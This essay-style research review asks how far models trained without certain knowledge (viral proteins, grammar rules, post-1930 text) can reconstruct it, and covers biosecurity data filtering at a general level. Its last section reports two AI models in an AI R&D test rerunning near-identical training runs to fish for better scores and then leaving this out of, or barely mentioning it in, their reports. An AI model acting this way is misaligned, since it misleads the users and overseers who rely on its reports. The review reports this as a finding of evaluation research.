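A linear probe takes the activations $h$ that a sequence produces in the model, which for this version of Evo 2 are 4,096 numbers, and predicts a value

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b.$$

The researchers leave the model itself unchanged and choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit 37 examples for which they already have the answer. With 4,097 adjustable numbers, there are normally infinitely many ways to fit those examples exactly, so only the results on the other 332 show how well the predictions generalise.

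The probe results suggest that Evo 2 arranges viral sequences in a way that is related to their properties. The arrangement is useful in the way a town map without house prices is useful. Someone who learns the prices of 40 houses can use their locations to make moderately good guesses about the rest, which an unordered list of houses would not allow. The results do not show that Evo 2 could predict the viral properties without the labels, and its own scores on mutation effects suggest that it couldn't.

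A probe on Llama, which had no intended training in DNA, reached about 65 per cent of Evo 2's correlation on mutations and 56 per cent on virulence. Much of what the probes found was therefore available from the labels and from fairly crude features of the sequences. Evo 2's training may have supplied the rest, some of which could be general knowledge of proteins. For example, replacing a small amino acid with a bulky one in the tightly packed core of a protein tends to do damage in any organism.

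How researchers divide the examples also matters. The mutation probe trained on 400 labelled mutations from each set of measurements and was tested on other mutations from the same sets, so it never faced an entirely new set. In the virulence test, a probe could do fairly well by recognising closely related strains and giving each one a value similar to its labelled relatives. Wei and colleagues argue that a related objection to earlier genetic studies does not directly apply to their test, because they predicted a continuous value over whole genomes. But related strains can also have similar values on a continuous scale, so this doesn't rule out the shortcut.

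*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter controls. The work was defensive and aimed to detect genes for antibiotic resistance in samples of mixed bacterial DNA. The team warns that probes commonly learn a feature other than the intended one. To guard against this, they paired each resistance gene with another gene of similar length and chemical composition from the same genome, and kept all the genes from each genome together in either the training set or the test set.

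A simple linear probe scored a resistance gene above an ordinary gene in 88.8 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A second probe, which could give more weight to the most informative stretches of DNA and learned from labels for whole regions, did so in 97.7 per cent. Both probes used the same Evo 2 model, so a poor result may mean only that the probe was too simple, and a good result may be due in large part to the labels. Evo 2's training data included bacterial genomes, so this work is useful for its method but does not show a model reconstructing withheld knowledge.

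### Protein models with and without viruses

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) provides the missing comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, though for proteins rather than DNA. It describes copies of ESM-2 trained from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One filter removed all viral proteins, which made up 0.9 per cent of the training sequences. A stricter filter also removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins that resembled viral ones, more than four for every viral protein. Permitted biological data therefore contains many close relatives of what a developer might want to withhold.

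These relatives helped the models somewhat. From the smallest model size to the largest, the average correlation with measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins but with the relatives. The filtered models therefore got about 36 per cent of the benefit of greater size on viral proteins. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 13 to 60 per cent, and the team could train each model only once. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved as much as the unfiltered ones.

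This is perhaps the most direct measurement so far of generalisation to withheld biology. As with Rathi and Radford's medical text, larger filtered models did better than smaller ones but were further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

At the two largest model sizes, filtering did less harm to predictions of a viral protein's stability than to predictions of its fitness, which includes how well the protein works. This would be expected if stability depends mainly on physics that all proteins share, while fitness depends more on how a particular virus lives.

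The team also tested whether the models could predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds, using a probe trained on only 20 proteins, none of them viral. Removing viral proteins from pretraining lowered the largest model's precision on viral chains by 2.8 percentage points. This result is easier to interpret than those from BioRiskEval because the probe could not have learned about viruses from its labels. Whatever the filtered model could still predict about viral chains came from patterns it had learned on other proteins.

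Retroviruses were the only family for which removing viral proteins from the training data clearly damaged the prediction of mutations. The average correlation fell by 0.342, even though the cellular counterparts of retroviral proteins were still in the training data. This casts doubt on an explanation from Bigot and colleagues, who found that retroviral proteins were much less surprising to larger models and suggested that this was because many of them have counterparts in cells. If so, a model trained on the counterparts but not the viral proteins should have done fairly well. The unfiltered model seems to have learned about retroviruses mostly from retroviral proteins.

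For several other families, the loss was close to zero. The filtered model could have made up for the missing sequences by generalising, or the unfiltered model could have learned little about those families. The second explanation is likely for at least some of them, because ESM-2 does badly on viruses and the filter tended to do the most damage where the unfiltered model was strongest.

The models also showed little sign of transfer between viral families, which would be one way to reconstruct a withheld virus. When the team removed only viruses that infect humans, or only those that infect eukaryotes, a 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on the removed families and did about as well as before on the others.

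Further training on permitted data narrowed the gap. The team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which raised its average correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214 and closed 63 per cent of the original gap with its unfiltered twin. On a separate set of 16 viral tests, with no proteins related to the fine-tuning data, it closed 33 per cent of the gap. Part of the improvement presumably came from learning the task, because the same training also improved the twin, which stayed 0.091 ahead. Testing either model only before fine-tuning would have underestimated what it could do on viral proteins.

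Fine-tuning on viral sequences themselves largely undid the effect of filtering, in these models and on some of the tests of Evo 2.

### Whether to control the data

Some biosecurity proposals depend on how far such models generalise. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting newly created biological data into five levels, with no restrictions on the great majority of it and tight controls on the small part most likely to give models dangerous abilities. They assume that a model's abilities do not extend far beyond its training data, so it needs sequences from viruses that infect humans to predict or generate such sequences accurately.

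The protein experiments mostly support this assumption for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that records of what viral proteins do are especially important, though they note some evidence against this, as several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They say their scheme would need revision if models could generalise well enough from large amounts of a few types of data. A third of the benefit of scale is more than a strict reading of the assumption would suggest, but not enough to overturn the scheme.

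### A molecule generator and what it produced

In an earlier and more alarming example from chemistry, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues reported in 2022 that a molecule generator that a small American company used to look for new drugs had produced known toxic agents that were absent from its training data. They had set out to show how someone might misuse such software, and presented the result as a warning.

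The result shows that a generator can produce particular compounds that were left out of its training data. The permitted molecules contain many of the same parts as the withheld ones. In this respect, a withheld compound is more like butanol, which can be inferred from other alcohols, than like an arbitrary fact.

The researchers could recognise the known agents in the output because chemists had already identified them and recorded their structures. They had only predictions for the new molecules and chose not to test any. Someone without a list of known agents would have had to work out which candidates mattered, a difficulty Wren also had with fish oil and Raynaud's.

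Other experts doubted that the demonstration revealed much about real weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University. She said past programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the work.

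### From a prediction to something that works

The predictions from biology models are also modest in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in virulence, and one of 0.159 for only a few per cent of the variation in how mutations rank. Wei, Siegel and Henderson put the correlation for mutations at around 0.2 in their summary for general readers, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, and call it far too low for reliable malicious use. They had virulence records only for influenza A, so even the stronger result may not hold for other viruses.

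Designing a working organism is harder than predicting a property of an existing one. The Arc Institute has used Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, which pose no danger to people and might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The target was a very small virus with 11 genes. The model's pretraining data included bacteriophages, and the team fine-tuned it on thousands of genomes similar to the one they wanted. According to the Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, 16 of the 285 designs the team tested in the laboratory worked.

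## Models trained without a grammar rule, programming or modern physics

It is hard to say exactly where a withheld subject like virology ends. Evo 2's training data, for example, still contained the remains of old viruses. A rule of English grammar is much easier to define, and a computer program can find nearly every sentence that uses it. The models can also be small enough for a research group to train dozens of them, including controls. Other groups have withheld far more by training models only on text from before a certain year. They then tested the models on later developments such as programming and quantum theory.

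### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", which oddly puts "a" before a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model could learn this pattern without any examples of it. Their search program found 2,448 examples in a collection of about 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained some models on the full collection and others on a version that replaced those examples with the same amount of other text.

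The test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each had four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". A model got an item right only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four. Models trained on the full text got about 70 per cent of items right, compared with 47 per cent for models that had never seen the pattern.

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20 per cent of the time. The 47 per cent score is well above both figures. Simple statistical models that only count short sequences of words scored zero.

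The search program might have missed some examples. It found 17 of 18 in the last sample that the researchers checked by hand, and they took 300 as a generous estimate of the total it missed. To test how much a model could learn from 300 examples, they replaced that many of the real phrases with an ungrammatical pattern. The results hardly changed, so a few hundred missed examples probably don't explain the 47 per cent.

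They also replaced all the real phrases with an ungrammatical pattern, "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored only 37 per cent on the pattern they had seen, which was lower than other models scored on the real phrase without seeing it. Something in the rest of English apparently makes the real phrase easier to learn.

### Removing related phrases

Misra and Mahowald had several ideas about what that might be. Phrases such as "a few days" also put "a" before a plural noun. Sentences such as "five miles is a long way" treat a plural quantity as a single thing. "The beautiful five days" has the same word order as the target phrase. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which might be enough to make "a beautiful five" sound better than "a five beautiful".

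The researchers removed each kind of evidence in turn, along with the target phrase, and trained new models. They then measured how probable each model found the correct phrase $C$, given the words before it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{p_{\text{word}}(C)}$$

Here $|C|$ is the length of the phrase, and $p_{\text{word}}(C)$ is its probability if each word appeared independently at its usual frequency. Removing thousands of phrases also changes how common individual words are, and dividing by this probability corrects for that.

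| Removed along with the target phrase | Number removed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| "The beautiful five days" and similar | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few days", "a couple bottles" and similar | 55,373 | Large fall |
| All phrases treating a plural quantity as a single thing, including "a few days" | 62,744 | Large fall |
| Enough phrases to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large fall |
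| Random text, as a control | 571,874 | Smaller than the large falls |

On average, models that had not seen plural quantities treated as single things found the target phrase 36.5 per cent less likely.

This second removal is the strongest evidence that the models' remaining ability comes from related data. Removing only the target can show that some ability remains, but not whether it comes from missed examples, a built-in tendency of the network to prefer certain word orders, or related phrases. Removing the related phrases too leaves most of any missed examples in place and the network's design unchanged, so neither can easily explain why the models then did worse. The random control also rules out the loss of a lot of text as the sole cause.

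Removing the related phrases hurt the models' performance much less when the target phrase stayed in the training text. The models seem to have relied on indirect evidence mainly when they had no direct evidence.

However, the second experiment measured the probability the models gave the phrase, not how often they rated it above the faulty versions. A model might give "a beautiful five days" a lower probability than before and still rate it above "a five beautiful days". The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 47 per cent would remain after the second removal. It does show that it can be hard to guess which adjacent data matters, since the phrases that looked most like the target had almost no effect.

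### Fifteen grammar filters

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, applied the first kind of removal to many rules at once. They wrote 15 filters for a collection of Wikipedia text and trained 160 models of about 67 million parameters, half of them transformers and half LSTMs, an older type of network. They then gave the models pairs of sentences and checked whether the models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one.

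One filter removed every sentence whose subject contained a phrase such as "of lights", which was 18.5 per cent of the collection. Models trained on the remaining sentences then had to choose between "a sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "a sketch of lights don't appear". They could still learn that a verb agrees with its subject, and that the main noun in an object such as "a sketch of lights" is "sketch", but they had to combine the two facts to choose correctly. The filter lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for transformers and 23.2 for LSTMs.

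Across all the filters, transformers lost an average of 4.6 points on the rules withheld from them, and LSTMs lost 5.4. The filtered transformers still averaged 68.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They kept roughly four-fifths of their margin above chance, by the calculation used earlier for Anthropic's filter.

Not all of this required the models to work out a missing rule. Some filters removed examples of a rule only for particular words. One removed passive sentences that used any of the verbs in the test but left passives with other verbs, so the models could learn the rule from those and only had to extend it to new words. Models trained on the full text also struggled with some rules, so filtering could not make performance on those much worse.

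### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences served as indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* describes a way to search for them. The researchers estimated how much each sentence had influenced the model's grammatical preferences:

$$\text{influence of sentence } i \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's error on sentence $i$, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Similarly, $q$ is the gradient of its error on the grammar test, $N$ is the number of sentences, and $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. Roughly, a sentence scores highly if learning to predict it also changes the weights in a way that helps the model with the rule. The researchers adjusted the scores so that sentences with unusually large gradients would not dominate.

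For each of their 15 rules, Patil and colleagues left the direct examples in the training text, removed the 60,000 most influential other sentences (about 2.5 per cent of the total) and retrained the model from scratch. For every rule and in all five sets of models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one rule had little effect on most of the others.

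Five rules had enough direct examples to make the comparison. For these, removing 60,000 direct examples hurt performance less than removing the indirect evidence. But many other direct examples remained, so this doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more overall.

The influential sentences resembled the rule much more in structure than in vocabulary. At the median, they met some of the structural conditions for a direct example 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. When the researchers instead removed sentences with words similar to those in the test, accuracy fell less. Nobody has shown that scientific knowledge works the same way, but if it does, a blocklist of technical terms would miss much of the indirect evidence. The models were tiny, and the filters may have let through some direct examples, which the researchers did not check for by hand.

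### Above chance, but not by much

Other studies are less encouraging about what models can recover. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) as finding only weak generalisation. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four rules that some linguists think children could not learn from what they hear alone. The researchers trained models on up to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly the most a child hears by the age of five, and removed the direct evidence for the rules. These are the transformers' scores, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

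| Example of a correct sentence | Faulty version | 10 million words | 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? | 55.7% | 53.8% |
| The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 52.8% | 65.1% |
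| When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7% | 84.9% |

All these scores are above chance by a statistical test, but a model that is right 54 per cent of the time has hardly learned the rule. More text didn't help with the second rule.

Putting direct examples back at their natural rate had no consistent effect. In models trained on 50 million words, it raised the score on the second rule from 53.8 to 54.1 per cent and lowered the score on the third from 65.1 to 62.1. Indirect evidence may have already taught the models whatever they could learn, or the restored examples, at about 0.2 and 0.07 per cent of sentences, may have been too few to matter. Yang and colleagues counted a sentence as direct evidence only if it supported the right rule and ruled out a simpler wrong one, so many of the sentences they left in could still have been useful.

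Training data probably gives models more evidence about a withheld grammar rule than about a withheld hazardous subject. Almost every English sentence contains some evidence about how nouns, verbs and clauses fit together, while very few documents bear on any particular fact in virology. This may partly explain why models trained without a grammar rule often beat chance, while the strongly filtered biology model did not.

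### A model from 1930 tries to write Python

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on nothing written after 1930. Its training data was 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so the researchers could test whether a model that had read nothing about programming could learn to write programs in Python.

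Nobody could deduce Python's notation from old books, because its inventors could have chosen different words and symbols. The researchers therefore included randomly chosen Python functions in each prompt as examples. They gave the models 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. If a model has probability $p$ of success on each independent attempt, the chance that it solves the problem is

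$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{100}.$$

A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average would therefore have a 63 per cent chance of getting credit. This scoring method is useful for detecting the first signs of an ability, but much less useful for judging whether someone could rely on it.

Levine and colleagues compared historical models of several sizes with "modern twins" of the same design trained on web text. The historical models did much worse, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. Their only correct programs were single lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

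The most interesting success involved a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The prompt contained a program for encoding a message, and the model had to write one for decoding it. It copied the program and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that the model understood the idea of an inverse function, which is plausible because old textbooks contain plenty of material on arithmetic and ciphers. But a model that tends to copy examples with small changes might also make the right change by chance at least once in 100 attempts.

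Larger models may have done better because they were better at applying what they learned from old books about logic and arithmetic, or because they were better at imitating examples. The prompt supplied part of the withheld knowledge, so the test does not show that a model can reconstruct programming from old text alone. The test is closer to giving a few pages on a withheld subject to a model that had not been trained on it.

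Unlike the unfiltered twin in the biology experiment, the modern twin was trained on entirely different text from talkie. On general tests, talkie did worse than the twin, and removing questions that someone in 1930 could not have answered only halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining gap comes from errors in scanned text and a different mix of subjects. Some of the gap in programming may have the same causes, though the twin's web text also contained programs.

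### GPT-1900 and the new physics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla has tried something similar with GPT-1900, a small model with 3.29 billion parameters, to see whether it could arrive at ideas from relativity and quantum theory.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one version, lists four stages of training:

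1. Pretraining on 22 billion tokens of text, which the card describes as pre-1900.
2. Further pretraining on physics texts.
3. Fine-tuning on physics, starting from the result of the previous stage.
4. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

In the last stage, the model gets evidence that nineteenth-century physics could not explain and has to reason about why. Examples include radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The finished model scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, but the card does not explain what that means in terms of right and wrong answers. According to the card, this version comes from the training step at which the evaluation score peaked, and choosing a model by its best score on a test tends to inflate that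 score. The card calls this model an earlier milestone and names a later version, v11, as the best.

Even a high score would not show that the model had discovered anything unaided, because the prompts contain hints. Physicists in 1900 had many unsolved problems and did not know which ones would overturn their theories. The prompts give GPT-1900 some of the problems that did, and include the information that existing physics fails to explain them. They therefore reveal that there is something to find, which the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also knew from the start.

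The rewards can also give away information. Suppose a grader who knows modern physics marks each answer from 0 to 4. A single mark can carry at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information. The training reached its peak at step 385, and if each step used just ten answers, the marks could carry up to

$$385 \times 10 \times 2.3 \approx 8{,}900 \text{ bits},$$

or about 1,100 characters of ordinary computer text. That would be enough to write out the basic idea of quantum theory several times over. Training is far less efficient than this, and a grader that rewarded only clear reasoning would give away much less. But if the rewards depend on closeness to the accepted answer, the model may be learning modern physics from its marks.

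Fine-tuning may have added more modern knowledge to GPT-1900. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that the model's instruction training used answers freely written by modern language models. Those answers might reflect a modern understanding of physics even if they never mention quantum theory.

GPT-1900's failures are also weak evidence about whether the physics of 1900 contained enough to infer relativity, because the model knows so little science. Luo and colleagues gave historical models a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren. On the harder questions, which mostly have four options, GPT-1900 scored 23.9 per cent before instruction training, no better than guessing, while talkie scored 35.6 per cent. The test's modern wording may account for some of GPT-1900's low score. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in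 1800s prose, the model's score rose from 32.3 to 36.0 per cent.

### Text from after the cutoff

Training a model only on old documents can also fail to withhold later knowledge. Levine and colleagues write that historical models are free of contamination "by construction", but in the same article they describe asking one such model, talkie, who was president of the United States in 1936. It correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of the laws he had signed.

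Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a well-informed model might have guessed his name, but it could not have guessed that there would be an Agricultural Adjustment Act or an Emergency Banking Act. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to imperfect filtering. The model dated both acts to 1935, but they were passed in 1933. Leaked knowledge can therefore be patchy, and mistakes in an answer don't prove that the model inferred it.

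A leak is much harder to spot when a model might plausibly work out the withheld idea itself. If GPT-1900 suggested that light comes in packets of energy, the idea could have come from the evidence in the prompt or from a stray page of a later textbook in its training data. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a model card from Hla's account, mhla, says that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". The card also describes a second, cleaner series of models that starts from a different base and uses physics texts filtered for anachronisms.

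The version that scored 0.58 probably belongs to the standard series, because its card lists a base trained on 22 billion tokens and the standard base is labeled "22btok". Neither card specifies how much later text got into the training data or what it was about, so the score can't be taken as evidence of reconstruction.

Luo and colleagues traced how such text gets past a date filter. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Almost all of it came from books in Harvard's library, and the filter used the main date in each catalogue entry. For a journal or other series, that date can be the year of the first volume, so a series that began in 1900 and continued for decades could pass in full. This explains how information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 reached the model.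 Modern library stamps and web addresses can also end up in scanned books, and another historical model sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google".

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events. They then used a modern language model to check whether each answer contained correct information that was not in the question.

| Model, after instruction training | Events before the cutoff described correctly | Events after the cutoff described correctly |
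|---|---|---|
| talkie (1930) | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913), larger instruction set | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low leak rates may understate how many later events appear in the training text, because the models also failed to describe many events from before their cutoffs. talkie described only about half of those earlier events. If it described leaked events at the same rate, its training text would contain about $0.9 / 0.533 \approx 1.7$ per cent of later events. The same calculation gives about 3 per cent for TypewriterLM. These estimates rest on only about nine events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, and they could be too high if some of those answers were lucky guesses. They could also be too low, since a leaked event may appear in just one or two documents and be harder to recall.

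A less direct test did not detect the problem. Levine and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both measured how surprising descriptions of events from different decades were to historical models. Surprise rose around or after the cutoff, as expected if the filtering had worked. But an average over hundreds of events can rise even if the training data described a few of them, and Luo and colleagues say the measure cannot rule out leakage.

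talkie appears to be the largest historical model so far. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a successor comparable to GPT-3 that summer, but it does not seem to have come out. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a much better test of whether old physics implies the new. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem at that scale. A larger collection has more room for misdated documents, and a more capable model is likely to remember more of what they contain.

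## Working out the missing knowledge while answering

GPT-1900 and the other historical models were too weak to show what a model that reasons well could do with incomplete training data. Current models can write out pages of reasoning before they answer, trying several approaches and abandoning the ones that fail. A model that works this way needs only enough general knowledge to start from, even if it inferred nothing about the withheld subject during training.

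Written reasoning removes the main obstacle to combining facts, which is having to make several lookups in a row inside the network. The model can write down an intermediate result and read it when working out the next step. It can also detect a conflict between two steps and revisit them, which a model that has to answer immediately can't do.

Suppose a filter has removed every trace of the museum's opening hours, including any in the visitors' diaries. A model could still reason that the staff need a day off, that closing at the weekend would lose the most visitors, and that the day after the weekend is the natural choice. Monday is a good guess, but the director might have preferred Tuesday. The model can't confirm its guess by reasoning further, so someone has to go to the museum and check.

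### The argument from first principles

When Kyle O'Brien announced the biology filter in 2025, a reader argued that a strong enough model could work out the missing knowledge itself, since people worked out every existing technology without being able to read about it first. The reader said a developer could prevent this only by removing so much general science, or so much of the model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, that the model was no longer worth having. The reader added that news stories and fiction would leave "shadows" of the missing knowledge in the training data, which would make the job easier, but conceded that the task resembles invention and that language models had so far been bad at it.

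The people who first worked this knowledge out had laboratories, and much of what they knew at the end came from experiments. Their success therefore doesn't show that the same knowledge can be worked out by thinking alone. The argument that it can is weaker for subjects that depend more on experimental results.

Others doubt that the model would reason well. One participant in a later forum discussion suspected that it is disproportionately hard for a model to invent something in writing when the whole pattern is missing from what it learned to write. Rathi and Radford's filtered model that blamed botulism on bullying had a problem of this kind. If a model misunderstands the question, reasoning carefully will only take it further from the answer. But their model was tiny, and a larger one would be more likely to notice that it didn't know the word "botulism".

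Another reply is that withholding knowledge can be worthwhile even if a model can rebuild it. A forum post, *on excluding dangerous information from training*, argues that exclusion would not eliminate misuse but would make it significantly harder. A model that has read the documents can recite them with little computation, while one that has to derive the content needs long reasoning, may go wrong on each attempt, and needs a user who can tell when it has. In an ordinary chatbot service, the developer may also be able to see the attempt in the model's written reasoning, but not if someone downloads the weights and runs the model privately.

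O'Brien's own reply is that advanced biology may be useful mainly to a fairly small number of scientists, while the risk comes from the general public. A developer could then offer a filtered model to more than 99 per cent of users, and train a second copy on the removed material for biologists who register. On this view, a filter succeeds if it stops a novice, even if an expert could guide the model to the answer.

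This reply gets weaker as models do more of the work themselves. The team had argued earlier that a user with a search tool hardly needs the model. By autumn 2026, O'Brien thought that argument had relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. O'Brien knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude models that run experiments around the clock. A novice with such agents may no longer be limited by their own knowledge.

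Anthropic has decided not to use filtering as its main protection. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, wrote that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do in those fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei expected that it would work only if it removed a very wide range of biology and chemistry. This is roughly what we would expect if the first-principles argument were right, but a filter that missed some of the weapons text, or a test that measured general laboratory skill, would produce the same result. Wei gave no figures. O'Brien asked how rigorous the filter was, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

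### Proofs that were in no training set

The best evidence that models can reach knowledge nobody gave them comes from mathematics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, cites a result that OpenAI announced in May 2026. It concerns how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than $n$. An internal OpenAI model found an arrangement that disproves the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians helped verify it.

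GPT-5.4 Pro solved another of Erdős's problems, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said the solution came from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of the most elegant proofs. AI-assisted work has since settled more famous problems.

These results could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found them yet. They refute the simplest argument for filtering, that a model can only repeat what it has read. A known theorem should usually be easier to find than one that specialists had failed to find for decades, so a developer who left a known theorem out of the training data for one of these models could not assume the model would be unable to derive it.

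These models had, however, been trained on all the surrounding mathematics. A model never exposed to a subject would lack both the target result and, if the filter was broad, many of the methods that lead to it. The models also had a precise question, whereas someone trying to recover a withheld subject may not know what to ask. Zhang points out that in such mathematical cases people supply the problem, the criterion for success and the means of verification, and the model searches within them.

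### Why it helps to be able to check

Reasoning at length only pays off if the model can tell good attempts from bad ones. Suppose a derivation has $k$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$. If it can check only the finished result, it succeeds with probability $q^k$ each time, and needs on average

$$\frac{1}{q^{k}} \text{ complete attempts.}$$

If it can check every step before going on, it needs only

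$$\frac{k}{q} \text{ attempts at single steps.}$$

If a derivation has 20 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it needs on average about a million complete attempts if it can check only the final result, but only 40 attempts at single steps if it can check each one. Mathematics and programming are close to the second case. A proof-checking program can confirm or reject each line of a formal proof, and a programmer's tests show within seconds whether a change works.

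The check has to be reliable as well as cheap. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right, and suppose the checker accepts all of those but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted attempt is right is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

If one attempt in a thousand is right and the checker accepts 5 per cent of the wrong ones, only about 2 per cent of accepted attempts are right.

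Without an outside check, a model has to review its own work, and Zhang found models poor at this. Zhang described in everyday language how imaginary worlds behave and asked three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work out the laws, state them precisely and predict new cases. In one world, force is proportional to speed rather than to acceleration, as it is in ours. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world with four groups of laws.

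In a final stage, each model reviewed its own answers. In every world, it reported no mistake in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. With $p = 0.4$ and $f = 2/3$, the formula gives 50 per cent, so a self-review that found no mistakes would raise confidence in an answer from 40 per cent to at most 50.

In the most complicated world, the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often calculated the wrong amount because they reverted to real physics. Someone who used such a model to rebuild a withheld subject might therefore get a sound explanation with the wrong numbers in it. The test is harder than reconstruction because real physics interfered with the answers, whereas a withheld subject would agree with the rest of science. But it is also easier, because Zhang gave the models all the observations they needed.

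### Rediscovering a training method

Mathematicians' successes don't show how well a model would do when each check is slow and noisy. In a test closer to ordinary science, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

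Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the work that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement, and Owen's full report, published under the same title, puts Fable 5's share at 2 per cent.

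Both models overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Picking the best run raises the score by chance, even if the method is useless. If the scores vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of ten runs will on average be about $1.5\sigma$ above the true value. Both models noted in their written working that this would inflate their scores, but Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A user who couldn't examine the runs would have been misled, so relying on the models is a poor way to recover knowledge that the user cannot already judge.

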